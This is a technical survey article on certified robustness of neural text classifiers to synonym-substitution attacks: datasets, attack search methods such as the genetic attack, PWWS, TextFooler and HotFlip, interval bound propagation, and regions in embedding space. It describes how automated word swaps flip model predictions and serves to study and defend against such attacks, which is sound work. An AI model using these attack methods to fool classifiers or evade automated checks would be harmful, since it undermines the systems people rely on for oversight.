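# Certified robustness of text classifiers to synonym substitution

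## Synonym attacks on text classifiers and what a certificate is

Certified robustness to synonym substitution is a mathematical guarantee that replacing words in a particular text with listed near-synonyms, in any combination, will not change the label a text classifier assigns. Researchers began to prove such guarantees for neural networks in 2019, after several experiments had found that accurate classifiers often switch labels when a few words are replaced with near-synonyms. Each guarantee holds only for one text, one trained network and one list of permitted replacements. Much of the research concerns what to include in that list and how to verify the label for every combination of replacements by computer.

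### The tasks

Text classification means assigning predefined categories to free-text documents (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015, *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*). In sentiment analysis the categories are usually positive and negative. The IMDB dataset holds 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing, and the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) holds about 9,600 single sentences. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) report in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that IMDB reviews average 234 words and SST sentences 17. This difference matters because a longer text gives an attacker many more words to change.

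Topic classification uses more labels. AG News contains short news items labeled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology, with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing. Yahoo! Answers contains questions and their answers, each labeled with one of ten topics, with 1.4 million training texts. Zhang and colleagues built both datasets from larger public collections.

Unlike the other tasks, entailment takes a pair of sentences as input. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The standard dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one new sentence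 of each kind. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples in their instructions were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, a sentence about puppies chasing a stick for neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch for contradiction. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, with premises averaging 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3.

Small changes of wording are more likely to change the correct label here than in a film review. Replacing "dogs" with "puppies" in "There are dogs outdoors", for example, gives a sentence that no longer follows from the caption. People also disagree about the labels of unaltered pairs. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments on each of some 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them.

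### Word vectors and class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, typically a list of 300 numbers. GloVe is a widely used public collection of word vectors, computed from how often words occur near one another in a very large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

Antonyms also appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". Treating these neighbours as synonyms would turn a complaint about prices into praise.

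Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts trained word vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

- Each listed pair of antonyms adds a penalty if its distance is below 1.
- Each listed pair of synonyms adds a penalty that grows with its distance.
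- Each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original vectors adds a penalty if the two have moved further apart.

The third penalty preserves what the original vectors had captured about the rest of the vocabulary. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two dictionaries of word relations, the procedure raised the rank correlation between GloVe distances and human similarity judgments from 0.41 to 0.58. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and the new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitted vectors are therefore a better source of synonyms than plain GloVe vectors, but some neighbours, such as "afford" and "London", are not synonyms.

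From the word vectors the network computes, layer by layer, one number for each label: the class scores. The label with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. If a positive review gets 2.1 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative", the margin is 1.5. A margin above zero means a correct prediction and a margin below zero a wrong one, so an attacker who wants to cause an error has to push the margin across zero. (A standard formula, the softmax, also converts the scores into percentages, which papers report as the model's confidence.)

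### Attacks by synonym

Replacing one word with a synonym can change a text classifier's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an IMDB review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". An ordinarily trained network labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found", though any reader would still understand it as negative.

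Other published examples are less clear-cut. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" in a film review, using a substitute from WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations. The classifier's prediction flipped from positive, at 97% confidence, to negative. But a laughable film is quite plausibly a bad one, so a lower score seems reasonable.

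Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks of this kind change a text's meaning along with its label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, they showed 100 successfully attacked reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original label. This suggests that the attacks usually preserve meaning, though roughly one answer in thirteen agreed with the attacked model, and the test covered only sentiment.

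Attackers find these substitutions by automatic search. Most of the usual methods are black-box, meaning that the attacker can submit texts and see the resulting probabilities but knows nothing of the network's internals. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most damaging ones and randomly changes the results. PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, swaps in WordNet synonyms one at a time, starting where both the original word and its replacement affect the probability most. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it, then replaces words starting with the most influential. The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues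 (2017) introduced in *HotFlip*, is by contrast a white-box attack that uses the network's gradients to estimate which single swap would raise the error most.

The genetic attack changed the label on 97% of the IMDB reviews it tried and 70% of the SNLI pairs, where it could alter only the hypothesis. TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a large pre-trained language model, on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while replacing about 6% of the words. These figures can't be used to rank the search methods because each attack had its own word list and limits. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. When they adapted it to words, they imposed strict conditions on similarity and part of speech, partly because swapping "good" for "bad" ought to change the label. These conditions and the shortness of the SST sentences left few substitutions to try, and the attack broke only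 41 sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

### Why searching and counting both fall short

A successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust on that text, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed a substitution that changes the label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, report an example from SST, a sentence about the kind of film that Hollywood "too rarely provides". HotFlip found no substitution that changed the model's positive label, but trying every permitted variant showed that replacing "provides" with "gives" changed it.

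Training a classifier on attacked texts does not necessarily make it harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the IMDB training set and retrained their model. It classified those 1,000 almost perfectly but was no harder to attack on new reviews.

The obvious alternative is to try everything. Write S(x, i) for the substitution set at position i of a text x, meaning the words, including the original, that an attacker may put there. The perturbation space is the set of all texts that one can make by choosing one word from each substitution set. Its size is the product of the sizes of the sets:

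|S(x, 1)| × |S(x, 2)| × … × |S(x, L)|, for a text of L words.

These products grow very fast. Jia and colleagues found that IMDB reviews have a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Just 103 words with one alternative each give about 10³¹ combinations. A machine that classified a billion texts a second would need some 300 trillion years to classify that many.

Enumeration works on short texts if the attacker has a small budget δ, the maximum number of words changed in one text. With the synonym lists of Huang and colleagues, the largest perturbation space of any SST test sentence holds 49 texts for δ = 1, 674 for δ = 2 and 5,136 for δ = 3. They could not finish the enumeration for δ = 6. Enumeration is a useful check on other methods in small cases because its results are exact, but it is infeasible for a full-length review in which every word may change.

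### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the predicted label is the same on every text in the perturbation space of one input. The trick is to avoid visiting the texts one by one. Suppose the prediction on the original text is correct, and let m be the smallest margin that the classifier produces anywhere in the perturbation space. If m is above zero, no substitution works. Computing m exactly is usually out of reach, but a verifier can often compute a cheaper number b that is guaranteed to be no larger than m. Then:

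- if b > 0, m > 0 as well, and the text has its certificate;
- if b ≤ 0, nothing follows.

If the true worst margin is 0.4, no attack on the text can succeed. A verifier that computes a lower bound of b = 0.1 proves this robustness, but a cruder one that computes b = −0.3 for the same text and network proves nothing.

A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose label can be changed within the stated space. It is incomplete if it sometimes fails to certify a robust input. Complete methods give exact answers, but Huang and colleagues note that they amount to exhaustive search for the worst case and scale badly. Nearly all practical work on text therefore accepts incompleteness. A certificate must still be sound, because an unsound one gives no more guarantee than a failed attack.

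The first two papers to certify neural text classifiers appeared in September 2019, one by Jia and colleagues at Stanford and the other by Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. Provable defences for simpler models, such as linear spam filters, are older. Both papers use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word at once, while Huang and colleagues limited the number of changes. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, whereas searching the same reviews for adversarial examples with the genetic attack took over 3 hours.

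### Measuring accuracy

Each measure of accuracy is a share of the test inputs and has several names in the literature. The table lists these names beside the terms Huang and colleagues use.

| Measure | Inputs that count | Name in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct on the unmodified text | Nominal accuracy |
| Accuracy under attack | Still correct after one particular search for bad substitutions | Adversarial accuracy |
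| Robust accuracy | Correct on every text in the perturbation space | – |
| Enumerated accuracy | The same as robust accuracy, computed by running the model on every text | Oracle accuracy |
| Certified accuracy | Correct, and with a certificate | IBP-verified accuracy |

For a sound verifier these measures fall into a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

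The first inequality holds because the verifier is sound, meaning that every certified input is robust, though some robust inputs may lack a certificate. The second holds because a robust input survives every search, while some fragile inputs also survive a weak one. The third holds because an attack can only reduce the number of correctly classified inputs. For example, if a model classifies 880 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, an attack breaks 150 of those, and a verifier certifies 600, then robust accuracy lies between 60% and 73%. Only a better verifier or a stronger attack can narrow that range.

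Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are comparable only if the attack and the certificate use the same perturbation space. The original genetic attack looked up neighbours of the already altered text, so it could replace one word several times and drift away from the original text. Jia and colleagues instead fixed each substitution set from the original text before running the attack. Otherwise, the attack could have reached texts that no certificate covered, and accuracy under attack might have been lower than certified accuracy even if the proof was correct.

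Certified accuracy is also an average over test inputs, whereas a certificate applies to one input. A model with 70% certified accuracy offers no guarantee for a new review until someone runs the verifier on it, and retraining the network voids all earlier certificates. The correct label of a new review is also unknown, so the verifier can show only that the listed substitutions don't change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

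## How sets of allowed word substitutions are built

A certificate covers only the texts in the perturbation space, and the substitution sets determine which texts those are. The rules of the attack are much the same throughout this research. The attacker receives a text x of L words and may replace the word at position i with any other member of S(x, i). Inserting, deleting and reordering words are not allowed, so every variant also has L words. With a budget δ, the perturbation space is

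{x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i, and x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most δ positions}.

Setting δ = L allows every word to be substituted, which gives the full product of the sets. A certificate covers every text in the space, including those that no known attack would find, so it holds regardless of how much the attacker knows about the network or how well they search.

### Counting the variants

Take the phrase "a dull film with great actors" and suppose that the lists permit these replacements:

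| Word | Permitted replacements | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 |
| dull | boring, tedious | 3 |
| film | movie | 2 |
| with | none | 1 |
| great | superb, terrific, excellent | 4 |
| actors | performers | 2 |

With no limit on the number of substitutions, there are 1 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 48 variants, counting the original. With δ = 2, at most two words may change. One text has no changes, and 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 texts have one. For two changes, each pair of the four changeable words contributes the product of their numbers of replacements, so the six pairs give 2 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 17 texts. That makes 25 in all, and the other 23 variants change three or four words.

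In general, let aᵢ be the number of replacements at position i, not counting the original word. The number of texts with exactly k changes is then the coefficient of tᵏ in the product

(1 + a₁t)(1 + a₂t) … (1 + a_L t).

For the phrase above, this is 1 + 7t + 17t² + 17t³ + 6t⁴, which equals the total of 48 when t = 1.

Limiting the number of substitutions reduces the set of variants far more for a long text. A review with 103 changeable words and one replacement for each has about 10³¹ variants, but only 182,208 if at most three words may change (δ = 3). Huang and colleagues also studied typing errors in SST sentences, allowing one wrong key for each character. A sentence has many more characters than replaceable words, so the largest space for δ = 3 contains 1,436,026 texts, compared with 5,136 for synonyms.

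Some budgets limit the share of words that can be changed. Alzantot and colleagues let their genetic attack change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% in an SNLI hypothesis. They cut the reviews to 100 words, so the attack could change up to 20 words in a review but only about two in a typical nine-word hypothesis.

A certificate for the full product of the substitution lists also holds for any smaller budget, or if words are removed from the lists, because the full product already includes every text that remains possible. The converse does not hold, so a certificate for δ = 2 does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same when three words are changed.

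### Neighbours among word vectors

The most common method is to find synonyms using counter-fitted word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues took the eight words nearest to a given word w by Euclidean distance and discarded any more than 0.5 away. Jia and colleagues adopted this method and call the resulting list N(w). The counter-fitted vectors are used only to build the lists. The classifier uses a different set of vectors, which came from GloVe in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

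A set has at most nine words, including the original, but most sets are much smaller. Of the 50,000 words in the counter-fitted vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbour within the limit. About 32 words with full sets of nine would be enough to produce the median number of variants for an IMDB review, so most words in a review must have few replacements or none.

Words without replacements can distort an experiment. A word outside the vocabulary has no list of substitutes, so the attacker can never change it, and training for high certified accuracy strongly favours networks that base their predictions on such words. Jia and colleagues point out that this would be a valid way to score well but not a sensible defence in general, so they deleted all words outside the vocabulary from the IMDB reviews before the classifier received them.

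Another version drops the limit of eight. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, treat two words as synonyms if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least 0.8. Their vectors are also counter-fitted GloVe vectors, with one further correction applied. For vectors of length 1, a distance d and a cosine c are related by d² = 2 − 2c, so a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63. On such vectors this is a looser limit than 0.5, and a word in a crowded region could have dozens of synonyms. (*SAFER* also uses a second, larger list, built from chains of synonyms, to make random changes to a text while computing a certificate. The attacker may use only the first list.)

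Recent papers still use the original method. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) defines the substitution set by the same two limits, a maximum number of neighbours and a maximum distance. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still allows up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The method's main advantage is probably convenience, since it needs no dictionary, runs automatically over a whole vocabulary and lets researchers compare their results with those of 2019.

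### Dictionaries and paraphrase databases

Huang and colleagues took their synonym pairs from PPDB, a large database of English paraphrases, and kept only pairs with matching parts of speech. They tagged the words with the program spaCy, using its fine-grained tags, which distinguish forms such as "give" and "gives". The filter keeps most replacements grammatical, but it allowed the unnatural "fails aloud" as a replacement for "fails loudly" because "aloud" and "loudly" are both adverbs.

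WordNet, the dictionary behind the PWWS attack, groups words that share a sense. Its synonyms come from lexicographers and not from statistics, but there are few of them. Zang and colleagues note that many words, proper nouns among them, have no synonyms there at all. They preferred HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words by means of about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Each sense of a word has its own description. Their recipe has three steps:

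1. Select the content words of the text, that is, its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
2. For each one, list the words of the same part of speech that share a sense with it, meaning that one sense of each has an identical sememe description.
3. Put the replacement into the grammatical form of the original, for instance the past tense.

Zang and colleagues argue that this gives more candidates than WordNet and fewer bad ones than word vectors, which can offer any number of neighbours but bring in antonyms and merely related words as the limit loosens. However, the second step accepts any shared sense, even if the text uses the word in a different one, so a word with several meanings can receive replacements that don't fit the text.

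These differences matter when researchers test a certified model with ready-made attacks, because an attack with its own source of words can make substitutions the certificate doesn't cover. Bouri and colleagues tested their models against three attacks, one using words from WordNet, one from counter-fitted vectors and one from HowNet. Bouri and Saoud object more broadly that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, when a real attacker may use any word.

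### Sets that move and sets that stay fixed

At each step, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues picked a word from the already altered text, skipping common articles and prepositions, and looked up its neighbours. It used a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, to rank the neighbours by how well they fitted the current surrounding text. It kept the best four and chose the one that most raised the probability of the wrong label.

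Updating the allowed substitutions after each change is reasonable for an attack but makes a proof harder. Suppose "decent" is on the list for "great", and "adequate" is on the list for "decent" but not on the list for "great". An attacker can then turn "great" into "adequate" in two steps but not in one. Changing a word also alters the context of its neighbours, which can change the replacements the language model allows for them. The texts an attacker can reach then depend on the order of the changes, and the space of those texts is no longer a product of separate sets. Jia and colleagues stopped updating the sets for these reasons and because the attack had to run the language model again at every step.

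They kept the language model but applied it once, to the original text. A neighbour x̃ᵢ of the word xᵢ stays in the substitution set if

log P(window with x̃ᵢ) ≥ log P(original window) − 5,

where P is the probability that the language model assigns and the window extends six words to either side. With natural logarithms, this means that a replacement may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable. The slower language model of Alzantot and colleagues had allowed a window of only one word on each side.

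The test scores each replacement with all the other words unchanged. This keeps the sets independent, so the space of allowed sentences is again the product of the sets, but two replacements that each pass may read badly together. The threshold is also loose enough that, in one published example, the attack turned "can't wait till this comes out" into "couldn't wait unless this comes out".

Jia and colleagues used this filter only for testing. During training, the attacker could use any word in N(w), whatever the context, because they wanted the classifier to withstand the larger space and not adapt to the quirks of one language model. This choice is safe because filtering only removes words, so every text in the test space is also in the training space.

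### Lists that language models propose or check

Candidates can also come from a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Its top predictions fit the context but may not preserve the original word's meaning. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which describes an attack on models that process images and text together, gives the example of "I … you", where the model may predict "love" or "hate". The attack therefore relies mainly on counter-fitted vectors with a cosine threshold and uses a masked language model only for words that have no such vector. Jia and colleagues deleted these words.

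A verifier can use lists of this kind as long as each list is finite and fixed before the attack begins. But the lists differ from text to text, so anyone checking a certificate needs the same language model as well as the same classifier.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies the robustness of large language models and checks substitutions at the level of whole sentences. It takes candidate words from WordNet, neighbours among word vectors and specialist vocabularies. For each input it generates 1,000 altered texts, uses BERT to compare each with the original, and discards those whose similarity falls below a threshold chosen for the task. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, in which a large language model filled in hidden words, for not checking whether the results kept the meaning.

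*CluCERT* draws random samples from its pool to estimate how stable a prediction is. Unlike the lists described so far, the pool does not restrict the attacker, because the certificate covers any change of up to a given number of words, whatever the new words are.

A similarity check on whole sentences could also define the attacker's space, but that space would not be a product of per-position word sets, because two replacements might each pass the check alone and fail it together. A verifier that treats each position separately would still have to cover the full product, including the combinations the check excludes. Its certificates would remain sound, but it would fail to certify some robust texts.

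### Symmetry

Substitution lists are symmetric if a is a permitted replacement for b whenever b is one for a. A plain cosine threshold always produces symmetric lists, but the rule of eight neighbours may not. For example, "good" may be among the eight words nearest to a rare adjective, even though eight other words are closer to "good" than that adjective is. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume symmetry in their method.

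Symmetry affects what a certificate guarantees once a classifier is in use, because the classifier may receive a text x′ that somebody has already altered, and the defender never sees the original x. If the lists are symmetric and do not depend on context, x lies in the perturbation space of x′, so a certificate for x′ proves that the classifier would have given x the same label. Without symmetry, x may lie outside that space, and the certificate then does not cover it. A filter based on context can cause the same problem, because it selects substitutes for x′ using the altered surrounding words.

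### One sentence or two

Entailment tasks also require a choice of which of the two sentences the attacker may change. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes only to the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the prediction from entailment to contradiction. Jia and colleagues kept the restriction, though they note that an attacker could be allowed to change the premise too.

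Allowing substitutions in the premise as well as the hypothesis would produce many more variants. For a 14-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis, if half the words in each have one replacement, the hypothesis alone has 2⁴ = 16 variants and the pair has 2¹¹ = 2,048.

The premise and hypothesis would also need different lists. If both sentences mention puppies, replacing "puppies" with "dogs" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment, because puppies are dogs, but the same replacement in the premise breaks it, because dogs need not be puppies.

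## Word lists compared with regions of embedding space

A substitution set is a list of words, which a network represents as isolated points in embedding space. Most verifiers work on continuous regions, so they check a region that contains those points. Convex hulls and boxes are built from the vectors of the listed words. An embedding ball is defined without the list, so its certificate covers vectors within a given distance of the original word's vector rather than the listed substitutions.

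### Points, hulls and boxes

Take one position in a text and write φ(w) for the vector of a word w. The smallest of the four objects is the finite set of vectors φ(w) for the words in S(x, i). The convex hull adds every weighted average of them:

λ₁φ(w₁) + … + λₖφ(wₖ), where no λ is negative and they sum to 1.

For two words this is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. The box is larger again. Jia and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the words, which runs in each coordinate from the lowest value among their vectors to the highest. A box is convex, so it contains the hull as well:

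word vectors ⊆ convex hull ⊆ box.

An embedding ball contains every point within a distance ε of the original word's vector, regardless of which words are on the list. Balls are convex, so a ball contains the hull once its radius reaches the farthest word on the list, but it may still not contain the whole box. If the original word is at (0, 0) and its two synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a Euclidean ball of radius 1 contains all three words and their hull, but not the corner of the box at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the original word.

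The box around a set of word embeddings can be far larger than their convex hull. The eight-neighbour rule allows at most nine words, the original and eight substitutes, so their hull spans at most eight dimensions. In a 300-dimensional space the hull therefore has no volume, but the box usually extends in all 300 directions. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, note that this unnecessary volume can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

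The hull is harder to compute with than a box, which needs just two numbers per coordinate. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, tried to construct a hull around 1,904 points in 384 dimensions, but gave up because the time required grows like N^(n/2) for N points in n dimensions. The first linear layer doesn't require the full shape of the hull. A linear function takes its highest and lowest values over a hull at the corners, so a verifier can get exact bounds for that layer by trying each word. Interval bound propagation then continues with boxes.

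How much a box exceeds its hull depends on how the vectors lie relative to the axes. Two words at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have a diagonal segment as their hull and a unit square as their box. Rotating the space by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the segment. Jia and colleagues use this by passing each GloVe vector through a trained layer before computing the box. Certified training favors layer weights that arrange the vectors so that each hull nearly fills its box.

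Huang and colleagues instead made the region smaller by giving the classifier counter-fitted vectors, in which synonyms lie closer together. The number of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for an ordinarily trained network with δ = 1, while clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Why a proof carries over and a failure does not

If the margin is above zero throughout a region, it is above zero at every word vector inside it, so a proof for the hull or the box also holds for the word list. A margin below zero somewhere in the region doesn't prove that a listed substitution changes the prediction, because that point may not correspond to any word.

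Suppose the margin at a point (u, v) is 1.5 − u − v. At the three words above, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the margins are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the lowest value over the hull is also 0.5. At the corner (1, 1) of the box the margin is −0.5, so a verifier that uses the box can't certify this text, even though no substitution changes the label.

The hull can fail in the same way once the network is nonlinear. Suppose the only words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin is |u − v| − 0.5, which a very small network can compute. The margin is 0.5 at both words but −0.5 halfway between them. Even a verifier that is complete for the hull would not certify this text, so it is incomplete for the word list.

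### A region for a limited budget

A box can't express a budget. Each position varies independently of the others, so a box that contains every text with one change also contains the text in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore used a different region. Treat the whole text x as one long vector, with its word vectors placed end to end, and let p₁, …, p_M be all the texts that differ from x by a single substitution. Their region is the convex hull of x and the points

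x + δ(pₘ − x), for m = 1, …, M.

For δ = 1, this is the hull of x and its single-substitution variants. For a larger budget, they stretch that hull away from x by a factor of δ. They call the result a simplex, the general name for triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

The stretched region contains every text with at most δ changes. Suppose a text makes k changes at different positions, with k ≤ δ, and p₁, …, pₖ make one of these changes each. Its vector is

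x + (p₁ − x) + … + (pₖ − x) = (1 − k/δ)·x + (1/δ)·[x + δ(p₁ − x)] + … + (1/δ)·[x + δ(pₖ − x)].

The weights on the right are never negative and add up to 1, so the text is a weighted average of the region's corners.

Neither the simplex nor the box is always tighter, as an example with two positions shows. Suppose each position is represented by a single number that the attacker can move from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, the allowed texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simplex is the triangle with those corners, which has an area of ½ and excludes the forbidden text (1, 1). The box is the unit square, which includes it. With δ = 2, all four corners of the square are allowed. The simplex becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has an area of 2 and contains the whole box, whose area is still 1. The triangle's extra points include (2, 0), where the first word has moved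 twice the distance to its synonym.

For a linear margin the comparison is simple. Let cᵢ be the most that a substitution at position i can lower the margin. The true worst case for a budget δ is the sum of the δ largest values of cᵢ. The simplex gives δ times the single largest value, and the box gives the sum of all the values. If four positions have values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the results are:

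| Budget | True largest drop | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| δ = 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The simplex does best when the budget is small and many words have replacements with similar effects. Both regions are sound, so a verifier could compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

The number of corners doesn't grow with the budget, unlike the number of texts to enumerate.

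### What a radius means

Certifying a ball around each word vector is a method adapted from image classification, where a verifier checks whether the label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. A small change to a word vector usually gives a point that represents no word, whereas any small change to an image gives another image.

The certified radius of a text is the largest ε for which a verifier can prove that the label is constant within distance ε. The distance may be Euclidean, which gives a round ball, or the largest change in any coordinate, which gives a cube. (Wang and colleagues use the same term for a number of changed words, which is a budget.)

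A certified radius is meaningful only relative to the word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten leaves the classifier's answer on every text unchanged but makes its certified radius ten times larger.

The number of substitutions a radius covers depends on how far each one moves a word in embedding space. With Euclidean distance, k substitutions that each move a word by d move the whole text by d√k. A radius of 1 therefore covers any four substitutions at distance 0.5 but not five, and it does not cover a single substitution at distance 1.1.

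Many certified balls contain no text other than the original input. Casadio and colleagues tested this on questions such as "are you a chatbot", representing each sentence by a single vector. The largest radius they could verify was 0.001, but the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart, so the proofs were correct but covered hardly any text that a user might type.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares radii with distances between words, using a small classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling with one letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonym pairs, and a radius of 0.005 overlaps the range of synonym distances on a dataset of online comments. The comparison is rough because a substitution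 moves one position a long way, while a ball of a given radius allows every position to move a little at once.

Larger balls have the opposite problem of including words that should change the label. With GloVe vectors, a ball that reaches the synonyms of "expensive" may well contain "cheaper" too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) expresses this conflict with two distances, one from a text to the farthest edit on a declared list of meaning-preserving edits, and the other from the text to the nearest edit on a list of meaning-changing edits, such as negations. A ball around the text can include the first list and exclude the second only if the first distance is smaller. A small first distance is not enough, because a system that gives every text the same vector reduces it to zero but can't tell texts apart.

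### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed study of balls around words in embedding space, in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance from its vector to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They varied the embeddings of one or more chosen words and held the rest fixed. Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, so they computed lower and upper bounds on it.

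Two verifiers, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, give a lower limit on the safe radius by proving that the label is constant within some distance. A tree search gives the upper limit. It replaces first one word and then more, choosing from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words and keeping only replacements with a compatible part of speech. If a replacement changes the label, the safe radius is no larger than the distance to that replacement.

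The table gives their averages for single-word changes over 100 texts from each dataset, with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. The unit is the distance between the two words farthest apart in the vocabulary. NEWS is a collection of short news texts in seven categories.

| Dataset | Proved safe up to | Upper limit from search |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 |
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 |
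| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 |

The limits are too far apart to locate the true radius. Where the search found no successful replacement, La Malfa and colleagues recorded the maximum distance of 1, so an average close to 1 largely reflects failed searches. The proved radius shrinks when more words may change. On AG News, again with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors but in unscaled units, it fell from 0.040 for one word to 0.020 for two and 0.013 for three.

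On SST, with vectors trained for the task, increasing the number of dimensions from 5 to 100 reduced the proved radius from 0.278 to 0.002 and raised clean accuracy from 75% to about 82%. Counter-fitting helped most in low dimensions. On AG News with 5-dimensional vectors, it raised the proved radius from 0.072 to 0.145 in unscaled units.

For some IMDB reviews, the proved radius was greater than the distance between any two words in the vocabulary, so replacing any single word, even with a non-synonym, cannot change the label. For a single substitution, this guarantee is stronger than the one a synonym list gives, but it doesn't cover several substitutions at once. It is also not always desirable. One word should rarely decide the label of a long review, but replacing "good" with "terrible" in a short sentence ought to change the label.

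The upper limits also provide little information about synonyms, because the search checked grammar but not meaning. In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", it replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the prediction changed from negative to positive, which is hardly an error. La Malfa and colleagues caution that in high-dimensional GloVe vectors a single distance retains too little information to show whether a change of wording matters.

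### The embedding gap

Most vectors in an embedding space do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and language the embedding gap. They also use the term for cases in which sentences with different meanings have nearby vectors.

They measured the gap on two sets of questions, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other requesting medical advice. They represented each sentence as a single vector, reduced to 30 dimensions. They drew a region around each training sentence and used the ERAN verifier to try to prove that the label was constant inside it. Then they generated altered versions of the sentences and counted how many fell inside any region. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the machine questions and the second is for the medical ones.

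| Region around each sentence | Regions verified | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

Nearly every proof succeeded for small cubes, but the cubes for medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. Large cubes contained many more, but proofs for them almost never succeeded. Boxes drawn around actual alterations of a sentence contained more altered sentences than the large cubes, and their proofs succeeded more often. On the medical questions, these boxes had about 200 times the volume of the large cubes, yet proofs succeeded ten times as often, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size.

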